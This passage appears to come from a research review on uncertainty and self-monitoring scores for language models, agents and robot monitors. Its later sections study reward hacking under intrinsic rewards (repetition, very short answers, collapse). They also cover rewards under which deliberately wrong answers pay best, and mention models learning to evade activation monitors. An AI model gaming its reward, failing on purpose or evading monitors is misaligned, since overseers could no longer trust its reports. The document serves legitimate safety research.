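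The forest was no better overall than the simpler method from 2022. Across all the training sets, thresholding on each answer's maximum entropy had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the forest. With the easy-and-hard pair, both had a median error of 9. The comparison somewhat favours thresholding, because maximum entropy was the best of 17 measures tried on the same tests.

How well the forest separated right answers from wrong ones within a benchmark was almost unrelated to how well it estimated the benchmark's accuracy (R² of 0.005 and 0.097 for the two training pairs). Some estimates were accurate even where the separation was close to chance. If the forest's scores for single answers are too high as often as they are too low, the errors cancel in the average.

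The test on chat was harder. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded replies in 11 categories of real user requests, and the researchers predicted each category's average grade after training on the other ten. The predictions clearly followed the grades for only four of the nine models. Good results on science questions did not guarantee good results on chat. Ministral 3 3B, for example, had a correlation of 0.98 on science questions and −0.22 on chat. Because the researchers also adjusted each prediction for the average of its training categories, the chat correlations show whether entropy can tell better categories from worse ones, but not whether it can estimate the grades themselves.

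### Representation dispersion

Another estimator uses how different a model's activations are from one question to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, take one activation vector from the final layer for each question and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

D = average of (1 − cos(h_i, h_j)) over all pairs i < j

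D is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions. Since it describes a whole set of questions, it can't show which answers are wrong.

The researchers used reference answers to sort each dataset into questions that a model got right and questions it got wrong. They then built sets of 100 questions with a chosen share of right answers, from 0% to 100%, and measured D for each. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets:

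| Share of right answers | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | QuAIL | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| 100% | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

Dispersion rises with accuracy in every column, but its level depends on the dataset. A dispersion of 0.080 corresponds to no correct answers on MMLU and about half correct on QuAIL, and it is higher than the dispersion for a perfect score on HellaSwag. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, every value is above 0.69. An operator who used the MMLU figures to estimate accuracy on another dataset could be far off.

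Li and colleagues present the last two columns and the IFEval results as a test of distribution shift, and conclude that dispersion remains a reliable sign of difficulty. The relationship does have the same direction on five datasets. But the researchers used labelled answers to build question sets of known accuracy, and compared each set only with others from the same dataset. They did not fit a formula on one dataset and use it to estimate accuracy on another. Sorting questions by correctness may also change the mix of subjects in each set. If a model's errors are mostly in mathematics, the wrongly answered questions will resemble one another, and this alone could lower D.

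Within one dataset, dispersion can estimate accuracy closely. The researchers fitted a curve from dispersion to accuracy on a labelled fifth of MMLU, used another tenth to choose the type of curve, and predicted accuracy on the rest. The average error was 1.4 to 2.2 points for three Llama models. They suggest that operators label 10 to 20% of their own data and use the same method to estimate accuracy on the rest.

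However, an operator who has labelled a random sample doesn't need the curve, because the share of right answers in the sample is already an estimate of accuracy. With 1,000 labelled answers, that estimate has an average error of at most about 1.3 points, and a fifth of MMLU is well over 1,000 questions. Provided the sample comes from the new data, the estimate doesn't depend on how any score relates to correctness.

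## Do the scores give warning when agents and robots are about to fail?

The scores sometimes give warning, but many mainly show that a task is hard or that a run has gone on for a long time. Language models' forecasts of their own success become too optimistic late in a run. Detectors that read a robot's internal states work well on some groups of tasks and hardly better than chance on others.

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by searching for documents, reading them and deciding what to look up next. An early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step. If an agent wrongly notes down Leipzig as Handel's birthplace, it may go on to search Leipzig's church records with high confidence at each step. Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model, as when a search engine returns an outdated page or a robot's gripper slips. A warning also has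 to come while someone can still act on it, which means before the agent does something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Scores based on repeated samples are hard to use for agents and robots. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations, and if the first run deletes a file, the second run starts without that file.

### Why good step scores can give a bad forecast

Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and an agent gives each step 90% confidence. If each step is right in 90% of runs, these scores are perfectly calibrated. But the share of runs in which all ten steps are right could be anything from 0 to 90%:

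- If errors are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.
- If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the runs, it is 90%.
- If every run contains exactly one error, it is 0%.

Lin and colleagues give the formula for two steps. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step is right, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes,

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two steps. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 when ρ is 0, 0.855 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.90 when ρ is 1. Multiplying the step scores assumes that ρ is 0, which calibration at each step doesn't establish.

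A product does give the right answer if each factor already takes the earlier steps into account:

R = Π_t (1 − λ_t)

R is the chance that every step is right, and λ_t is the failure rate at step t among runs with no earlier failure. If all the errors occur in the same runs, λ_t is 10% at the first step and zero afterwards, so R is 90%. These rates are hard to estimate late in a run because few runs get that far without an error. With a failure rate of 10% at every step, only about 5 runs in 1,000 would have no errors after 50 steps. R equals the chance of completing the task only if a single wrong step ruins it, but agents can often retry.

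In practice, the steps of a run tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Its planning program can compute how far the agent is from its goal, and the researchers counted a step as wrong if it increased that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 49% chance of 20 steps without an error, but the measured figure was 62%. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

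Multiplying confidence across steps also magnifies overconfidence. If an agent gives 95% confidence to steps that are right 80% of the time, the product over four independent steps is 81%, but the true chance that all four are right is 41%. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions and found that ECE rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains scored by multiplication. In the one setting with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

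### Forecasts during a run

An agent can also forecast the final result directly. At every step, Lin and colleagues had four models output the probability that the run would succeed. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did ALFWorld tasks, with at most 50 steps per task.

The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, the average forecast minus the success rate among the runs that had reached that point. A positive figure means overconfidence.

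| Model | Task | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. A single calibration score for all steps can hide this, because early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B had a pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125, but it went from 17 points underconfident at the first step to 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Recalibrating on all steps together cut the pooled ECE to a seemingly almost perfect 0.028 but left the late overconfidence nearly unchanged.

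An agent can become overconfident during a run even if its forecast stays the same, because longer runs fail more often. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the sixth. The published gaps imply that its average forecast only fell from about 49% at the first step to 45% at the sixth, while the success rate fell from 66% to 13%. Llama's forecasts rose instead of falling, from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten.

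The number of steps taken can predict failure quite well on its own. On ALFWorld, a baseline that Lin and colleagues fitted using only step count had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama. The models' stated forecasts had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.29, so Llama's were worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5.

Stated confidence did better on HotpotQA, where most runs were about equally long. For Gemini, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.50, and the model's own forecasts ranked runs clearly better. For Qwen2.5-32B, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.59 and the baseline 0.56, but 300 runs are too few to establish a difference that small. On ALFWorld, multiplying together Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in each step gave an AUROC of 0.73, but that product shrinks with every step, so it also partly measures run length.

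The ALFWorld runs also show that a warning may leave little time to act. The first wrong step came, on average, 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and the models' confidence in those steps was 86% and 84%. In about six out of ten runs with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agent used up undoing the damage. Errors are probably also more common on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

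Findings differ in other studies on how early failure becomes predictable. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested uncertainty scores on deep-research agents, which search for information over many steps and combine it into an answer. The scores separated failed runs from successful ones mainly near the end. Retrying finished runs that had low confidence in the last step worked better than stepping in midway.

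By contrast, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that linear probes on an agent's activations predicted failure from the first round of interaction, better than monitors that used only the agent's behaviour. A program that checked runs at several early points and stopped the unpromising ones saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. It aimed to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

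Both results can be right, because a probe can predict failure at the first step just by detecting that a task is hard, as Bulut found for mathematics problems. Detecting difficulty is enough to save computation, but not to identify when a particular attempt has gone wrong.

### Learning from the outcomes of past runs

Forecasts improve when researchers fit them to the outcomes of earlier runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarize the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numbers, including measures of how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step and how high it is at the start and end. They then use logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from these numbers.

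The method improved ranking moderately. Its AUROC was 0.75 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.70 for the token probabilities of the last step. On GPQA it was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the best score that needed no training. On HLE, an extremely hard exam, the gain was only from 0.63 to 0.64. Calibration on HLE improved far more, with an ECE of 0.03 compared with 0.43 for the best alternative. However, a formula fitted to graded runs can get much of this improvement just by matching the agent's low success rate.

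The formula uses the whole run, so it can help people decide whether to accept a result, but it can't warn of a failure in progress. Zhang and colleagues also trained one version on several other datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. It had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on these unfamiliar tasks, though a low ECE doesn't show that the scores rank successful runs above failed ones.

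In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to make better forecasts. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated its confidence that the run would succeed. Part of the training reward was one minus the forecast's Brier score, so the average reward was highest when the stated confidence equalled the true chance of success.

The first experiment used recorded runs from three simulated environments. The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones. The last column shows the trained confidence statistically corrected for step number and output length.

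| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training raised the AUROC a lot in all three environments, but in two of them a formula based only on step number and output length did better. After the correction, the AUROC for confidence was still well above chance, so the agent had learned more than how long runs usually last. The WebShop figures are rough because the test data contained only about 20 successes.

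The same training made token entropy less useful. In WebShop, the AUROC of low entropy as a predictor of success fell from 0.81 to 0.43. The trained agent concentrated its probabilities on far fewer tokens, and it was often most certain in runs that failed.

In a second experiment, Hathidara trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, with several attempts at each task so that attempts at the same task could be compared. Over the first three steps, when the step number doesn't help predict failure, the AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement for any version. Training therefore made the scores better at predicting early on which tasks the agent would fail, but not clearly better at predicting which attempts at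 a given task would fail.

These forecasts are useful for triage. After training, 56 to 66% of the most confident 10% of early steps belonged to successful runs, compared with 49% before training and 20% of all early steps. The ECE over all steps also fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

The tests used new tasks, but always in the environment where the agent had trained. For the paper's "transfer" to TextWorld, Hathidara trained the agent again there. Among attempts at the same task in TextWorld, the AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 in a paired comparison, but the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.51, about chance. These experiments don't show whether an agent trained on household tasks could forecast its success at online shopping.

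### Cars and robot arms

Researchers were trying to predict failures in self-driving cars before language-model agents were common. In 2020 Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced SelfOracle, which monitors images from a car's camera using a network trained to compress and reconstruct images of normal driving. If the network reconstructs an image badly, the scene is probably unfamiliar, and SelfOracle raises an alarm. In a driving simulator, it predicted 77% of misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead.

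Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on such a model's activations from runs labeled as successes or failures, and tests it on tasks not used in training.

A robot monitor checks its score many times during a run, so its threshold has to limit false alarms over the whole run. If each of 50 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt about 40% of successful runs. SAFE sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, in which the operator records the score throughout a set of successful runs, then chooses a threshold for each moment so that, say, 90% of successful runs stay below it from start to finish. The threshold can be higher when the score normally rises, such as during a grasp. The 10% false-alarm rate applies only if new runs resemble the recorded ones,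 so it may not hold on a new task.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) compares SAFE's network with several other detectors. Its main score is the Mahalanobis distance between the robot policy's current activations and those from demonstrations or successful runs. A second score predicts how far a proposed movement is from the one in an expert demonstration. The paper tests the detectors on 500 simulated runs in each of four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with the same robot policy throughout. It leaves three tasks in each group out of the fitting. The table shows the AUROC on tasks used for fitting, then on the tasks left out.

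| Detector | Objects | Spatial relations | Goals | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on successes and failures | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Detector that needs no failed runs | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Distance and movement scores together | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

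The detectors' performance depended more on the group of tasks than on whether they had been fitted on the task being tested. All four still performed well on unseen object tasks, but they were close to chance on the spatial tasks, even those used for fitting. The high figures are stronger evidence than those for agents because Lyu and colleagues compared runs of the same task and truncated them, which makes task difficulty and run length unlikely explanations.

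However, a task counts as unseen in this test if it is new to the detector, even if the robot policy has seen it before. The apparent improvement of the Mahalanobis distance on unseen long tasks is also doubtful, because another table in the paper has the two figures reversed (0.71 on tasks used for fitting and 0.64 on new ones).

With a fixed threshold, the distance raised few false alarms but missed many failures. In a separate set of 600 runs on the object tasks, it flagged 156 of the 259 failures (60%) and 3 of the 341 successes (0.9%). It flagged all 65 runs in which the robot reached an unsafe state. Like other anomaly scores, it can miss failures that stay close to familiar states. A gripper closing smoothly just beside an object may be one such failure.

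The score also worked on a real robot arm. Across six tasks, with 20 successes and 20 failures each, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for the movement score and 0.75 for the best measure of jerky movement. The researchers had trained the robot on these same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the score works on new ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also tested detectors on six real tasks and found that two signals each worked well on some of them, but only their combination worked on nearly all.

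### How early is the alarm?

An AUROC for whole runs doesn't show when a detector would have raised the alarm. If the score is the highest value reached during the run, a peak in the last second counts as much as one halfway through. *FailureSpot* (2026), which uses three tasks for fitting and seven for testing, therefore grades detectors at each moment. It also records what fraction of a failed run has passed when they first detect the failure. The time left before the damage matters more to an operator than this fraction, since 10% of a run could be half a second or half a minute.

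Lyu and colleagues tested directly whether a monitor's alarm could prevent harm. They placed an object beyond the reach of a real robot arm, so that trying to fetch it would push the arm towards its limits. The arm's built-in safety system had to stop it in all 20 trials without the monitor, but in only 4 of 20 with it, because the monitor paused the arm first in the other 16. This is good evidence that the warning came early enough for a robot that can simply stop. But every trial was bound to fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt successful work near the edge of the arm's reach.

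Some monitors can detect a fault only after it has begun. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a real robotic crane with a human operator. AWARE is a separate model from the system it monitors, so its scores aren't strictly self-monitoring scores, but it uses similar methods. It predicts the crane's next position from the operator's commands and estimates hidden properties such as the strength of each motor. It raises an alarm if the prediction errors or the estimated properties are far from their usual values.

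The researchers trained AWARE entirely in simulation, then tested it on 240 runs of the real crane. In 160 of those runs, they weakened a motor or made something hit the load or its cable. A normal run counted as correct only if there was no alarm, and a faulty run only if there was an alarm while the fault was present. AWARE's average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms across thresholds, was 0.93 with accurate motion tracking and 0.77 with ordinary cameras. The best other method scored 0.90 and 0.61, and random alarms scored 0.17.

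All of these runs used the same crane, and Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless change in operating conditions could trigger false alarms. The test also measures faults rather than failed tasks, so an alarm about a slightly weak motor counts as correct even if the load arrives safely.

Using only cameras, AWARE identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases. After a fault began, its estimates took about 80 time steps to settle, or four seconds at 20 measurements per second. That may be soon enough for a motor that wears out gradually, but it is too late to prevent a collision.

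## What happens when a model is trained to raise its own score?

When developers train a model to raise its own self-monitoring score, accuracy often improves at first, then falls while the score keeps rising. How soon accuracy falls depends on the model, the score and the amount of training data. Rewards that also depend on whether the answer is right can avoid the problem, but some of them let a model get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

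Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score's link to correctness holds for the answers a model usually gives. Training the model to raise its score changes those answers and favours any that score well, right or wrong. Before this training, a model might almost never repeat one sentence for a whole page, and a high average token probability may go with being right among its ordinary answers. But repeated text is very predictable, so a model rewarded for average token probability can raise its score by repeating itself.

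Training puts pressure on a score directly if the score is the reward, and indirectly if developers reward something else, such as test marks, that also affects how confident the model appears. A model trained against a monitor that reads its activations may likewise learn to evade the monitor instead of improving.

An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, without using a reference answer. Researchers use intrinsic rewards because reference answers are expensive and may not exist for problems that human experts can't solve.

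### Rewarding the most common answer

In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to each question, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. A majority-vote reward r is 1 for an answer that matches the most common one among the samples and 0 for any other. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. With a standard penalty for moving away from the current model, the best new probability of answer a is

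P_new(a) = P(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 1, each round multiplies the probability of the most common answer by e, about 2.72, before rescaling. Suppose a model starts out with a wrong favourite:

| Round | "Leipzig" (wrong) | "Halle" (right) | Other answers (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
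| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The self-consistency of "Leipzig" has risen from 0.50 to 0.95, and accuracy has fallen from 30% to 3%. If the correct answer, "Halle", had started at 50% instead, accuracy would have risen from 50% to 95% by the same arithmetic. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would rise from 40% to 49%, although the model would get much worse on half the questions.

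If the rounds continue, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right before training. The model then gives in one attempt the answer that a vote over many samples would have given before training.

This can improve accuracy, but it makes agreement useless as a warning of error. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on one question, where that answer is right, and 50% of the time on another, where it is wrong. Before training, enough samples would reveal the difference in agreement. After six rounds, the probabilities are 99.9% and 99.8%, so ten samples will nearly always be unanimous on both questions, and the wrong answer has become a self-consistent error.

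Real training moves only part of the way to the new probabilities at each step, but in the same direction. He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. On one problem, the most common answer made up 6.6% of the samples at the first step and 99% by step 50. In another experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already tended to give.

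### Why accuracy can fall to zero

Sharpening alone can't explain a complete collapse, because it should leave accuracy at the level of the original majority vote. The derivation treats each question separately and assumes that the most common answer never changes, but a real model uses the same weights for every question, so behaviour that earns reward on some questions can spread to others. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model for 1,024 updates to match one fixed set of votes. Agreement with those votes reached 100%, while accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems fell to zero.

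A rare type of answer can also take over if it scores higher than the right one. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove that this can happen, using an artificial model with three types of answer. The common wrong answer has the lowest certainty, the right answer has more, and a very rare wrong answer has the most. Training multiplies their probabilities by different amounts. In steps of one unit of their training parameter, the factors are 1, e and e² before rescaling:

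| Step | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At the start, certainty fails to track correctness only in the rare type, which makes up 1% of all answers. Since only one in 81 wrong answers is of this type, certainty starts with an AUROC of 0.99. By step 5, the rare type makes up nearly all the wrong answers, and the AUROC is below 0.01. A high AUROC before training therefore gives no assurance that the score will still distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the model is trained to raise it.

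### Five rewards and three forms of collapse

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

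| Reward | Formula | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Gradual decline |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/n) Σ H_t | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ log p_t(y_t) | Repetition |
| Sequence probability | Π p_t(y_t) | Very short answers |

The last two forms of collapse follow from the formulas. Every extra token lowers sequence probability, so leaving out the reasoning is the easiest way to raise that reward. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards adding predictable text. If the model adds 900 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.999 to a 100-token answer, the average token probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, though the answer is no better.

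Training with majority voting raised accuracy at first, and early on it matched or beat training with reference answers on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy then fell while agreement among the model's answers continued to rise.

Tuning mostly changed when the decline came. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for one pass through the data. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also make training favour the winning answer more strongly. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes. He and colleagues conclude that the decline is a fundamental limit. Their experiments support this for small models on mathematics problems, but don't rule out a better reward or training method.

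Some models also take longer to collapse than others. The researchers define collapse as the point where less than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that reference answers would have given. A wrong answer outside the majority correctly gets no reward, so the figure can fall this low only if nearly every sample is wrong and agrees with the majority. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with reference answers.

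### Why small training sets can be safe

Collapse did not occur when the training set was small enough. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. That seems a small difference, given that one model stayed stable and the other collapsed. Training may also stop changing the model once all eight sampled answers to each problem agree, because the method compares each answer's reward with the others for the same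 problem. With 32 problems, the model reaches that state quickly.

A harsher test used 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was wrong on all 32, and agreement was still rising. Yet accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. Training this way could therefore give a developer a better model whose agreement score is useless for judging its answers to the training problems.

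He and colleagues also found that sharpening a model on one problem can help it with another. When they trained on single problems whose top-scoring answers were mostly wrong, the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so they were favourable cases, and the result doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

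### Can self-certainty train a model stably?

The best case for intrinsic rewards comes from Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Its only reward is self-certainty, which for a vocabulary of V tokens is

−(1/(nV)) Σ_t Σ_v log(V · p_t(v))

With three possible tokens, self-certainty is 0 when each has a probability of one third, and 0.93 when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Unlike entropy, self-certainty depends strongly on how improbable the least likely tokens are. Changing the probabilities to 0.90, 0.09999 and 0.00001 raises it to 3.54, even though the probability of the most likely token is still 0.90.

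Intuitor uses self-certainty only to compare answers to the same question. If u_i is the self-certainty of answer i, its weight in training is

A_i = (u_i − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

Three answers with self-certainties of 20, 21 and 22 get weights of −1, 0 and 1, and so do answers with 30, 31 and 32. A model therefore gains nothing by becoming more certain of every answer by the same amount. But an answer with higher self-certainty than the others gets a positive weight even if it is wrong.

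Zhao and colleagues used a method called Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B to raise its own self-certainty score on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with reference answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training with reference answers. Self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500 better after Intuitor training than after training with reference answers. This is direct evidence that a score can stay informative, at least for a while, after researchers train a model to raise it.

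When the original, unchanged model did the scoring, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the trained one. Maximising self-certainty directly, without the relative weights, briefly raised accuracy but then also ended in collapse.

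However, the main result comes from a single pass through the problems, or only about 59 updates of 128 problems each. The original settings also failed on larger models, and training worked only after the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and took more samples.

Lu and colleagues later tested Intuitor on other models, with the same relative weights. These are their figures for Qwen3-1.7B:

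| Training step | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.03 | 0.096 | 73.4% |
| 80 | 61.54 | 0.028 | 0% |

Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, although Zhao and colleagues had reported steady improvement when training the same model on the same problems. The two groups used different settings, so relative weights evidently can work in some runs but don't always prevent collapse. The size of the fall also varies within the later paper, where Intuitor ended at 62.7% in another comparison. Self-certainty was still rising as accuracy fell, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

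On one question, the collapsed model had a higher self-certainty score for a wrong answer than it had for the correct answer earlier in training. The question required finding the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. At step 20, the model answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7. At step 115, its self-certainty was 101.6, but it left 142 out of its list after calculating that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then checked the list repeatedly without correcting the omission.

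Simple changes did not prevent the collapse. When only the two most certain answers to each question were rewarded, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When 40% of the answers were randomly discarded, accuracy ended at 15.1%. Each figure comes from one run.

Lu and colleagues' own method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. One answer beats another if it is more certain at eight or more levels, and SIF rewards an answer that beats at least three quarters of the others. It also ignores answers under 550 tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, SIF's final average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 45.3%, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. SIF's best was 46.6%, so its accuracy had also begun to decline by the end of the runs, which lasted only 115 steps.

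A model's judgment of its own answer may be a safer reward when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Using the model's judgments as the reward worked much better than using average log-probability. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but partly recovered while its true success rate kept rising. The method still depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

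### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can also weaken a model's signs of uncertainty without using any self-monitoring score as a reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right earns more points on average than admitting ignorance.

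Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60, while the second guesses and scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers. A developer who selects or trains models by this score will prefer the second, although the first gives users a far better warning of failure.

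This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't measure how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks. The same group developed it further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). One remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected mark of

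p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing at 10% is a bad bet.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If reference answers are available, developers can reward a model for both being right and stating its confidence accurately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse which rewards do this safely. One family starts with a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

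reward = y − k(y − c)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and k sets the size of the penalty. For any positive k, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance p of being right, which gives an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p).

Honesty about confidence isn't enough, though, because the model also affects p. It can deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and gets a reward of zero. The table compares this with honest attempts. "Penalty only" omits the point for being right.

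| Strategy | Penalty only | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, 80% chance of being right | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, deliberate failure has a higher expected reward than any uncertain attempt. With k = 2, it has a higher expected reward than attempts with less than a 50% chance of success. With k = 1, the expected reward is p², which always rises with p, the chance of being right. This version is equivalent to averaging the rule for penalising wrong answers over all thresholds t, with a weight of 2(1 − t).

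Tan, Lin and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B Instruct. In one dataset, the model answered questions from supplied documents after the researchers had removed two documents at random, which made some questions much harder. These are the accuracies after training:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
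| Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

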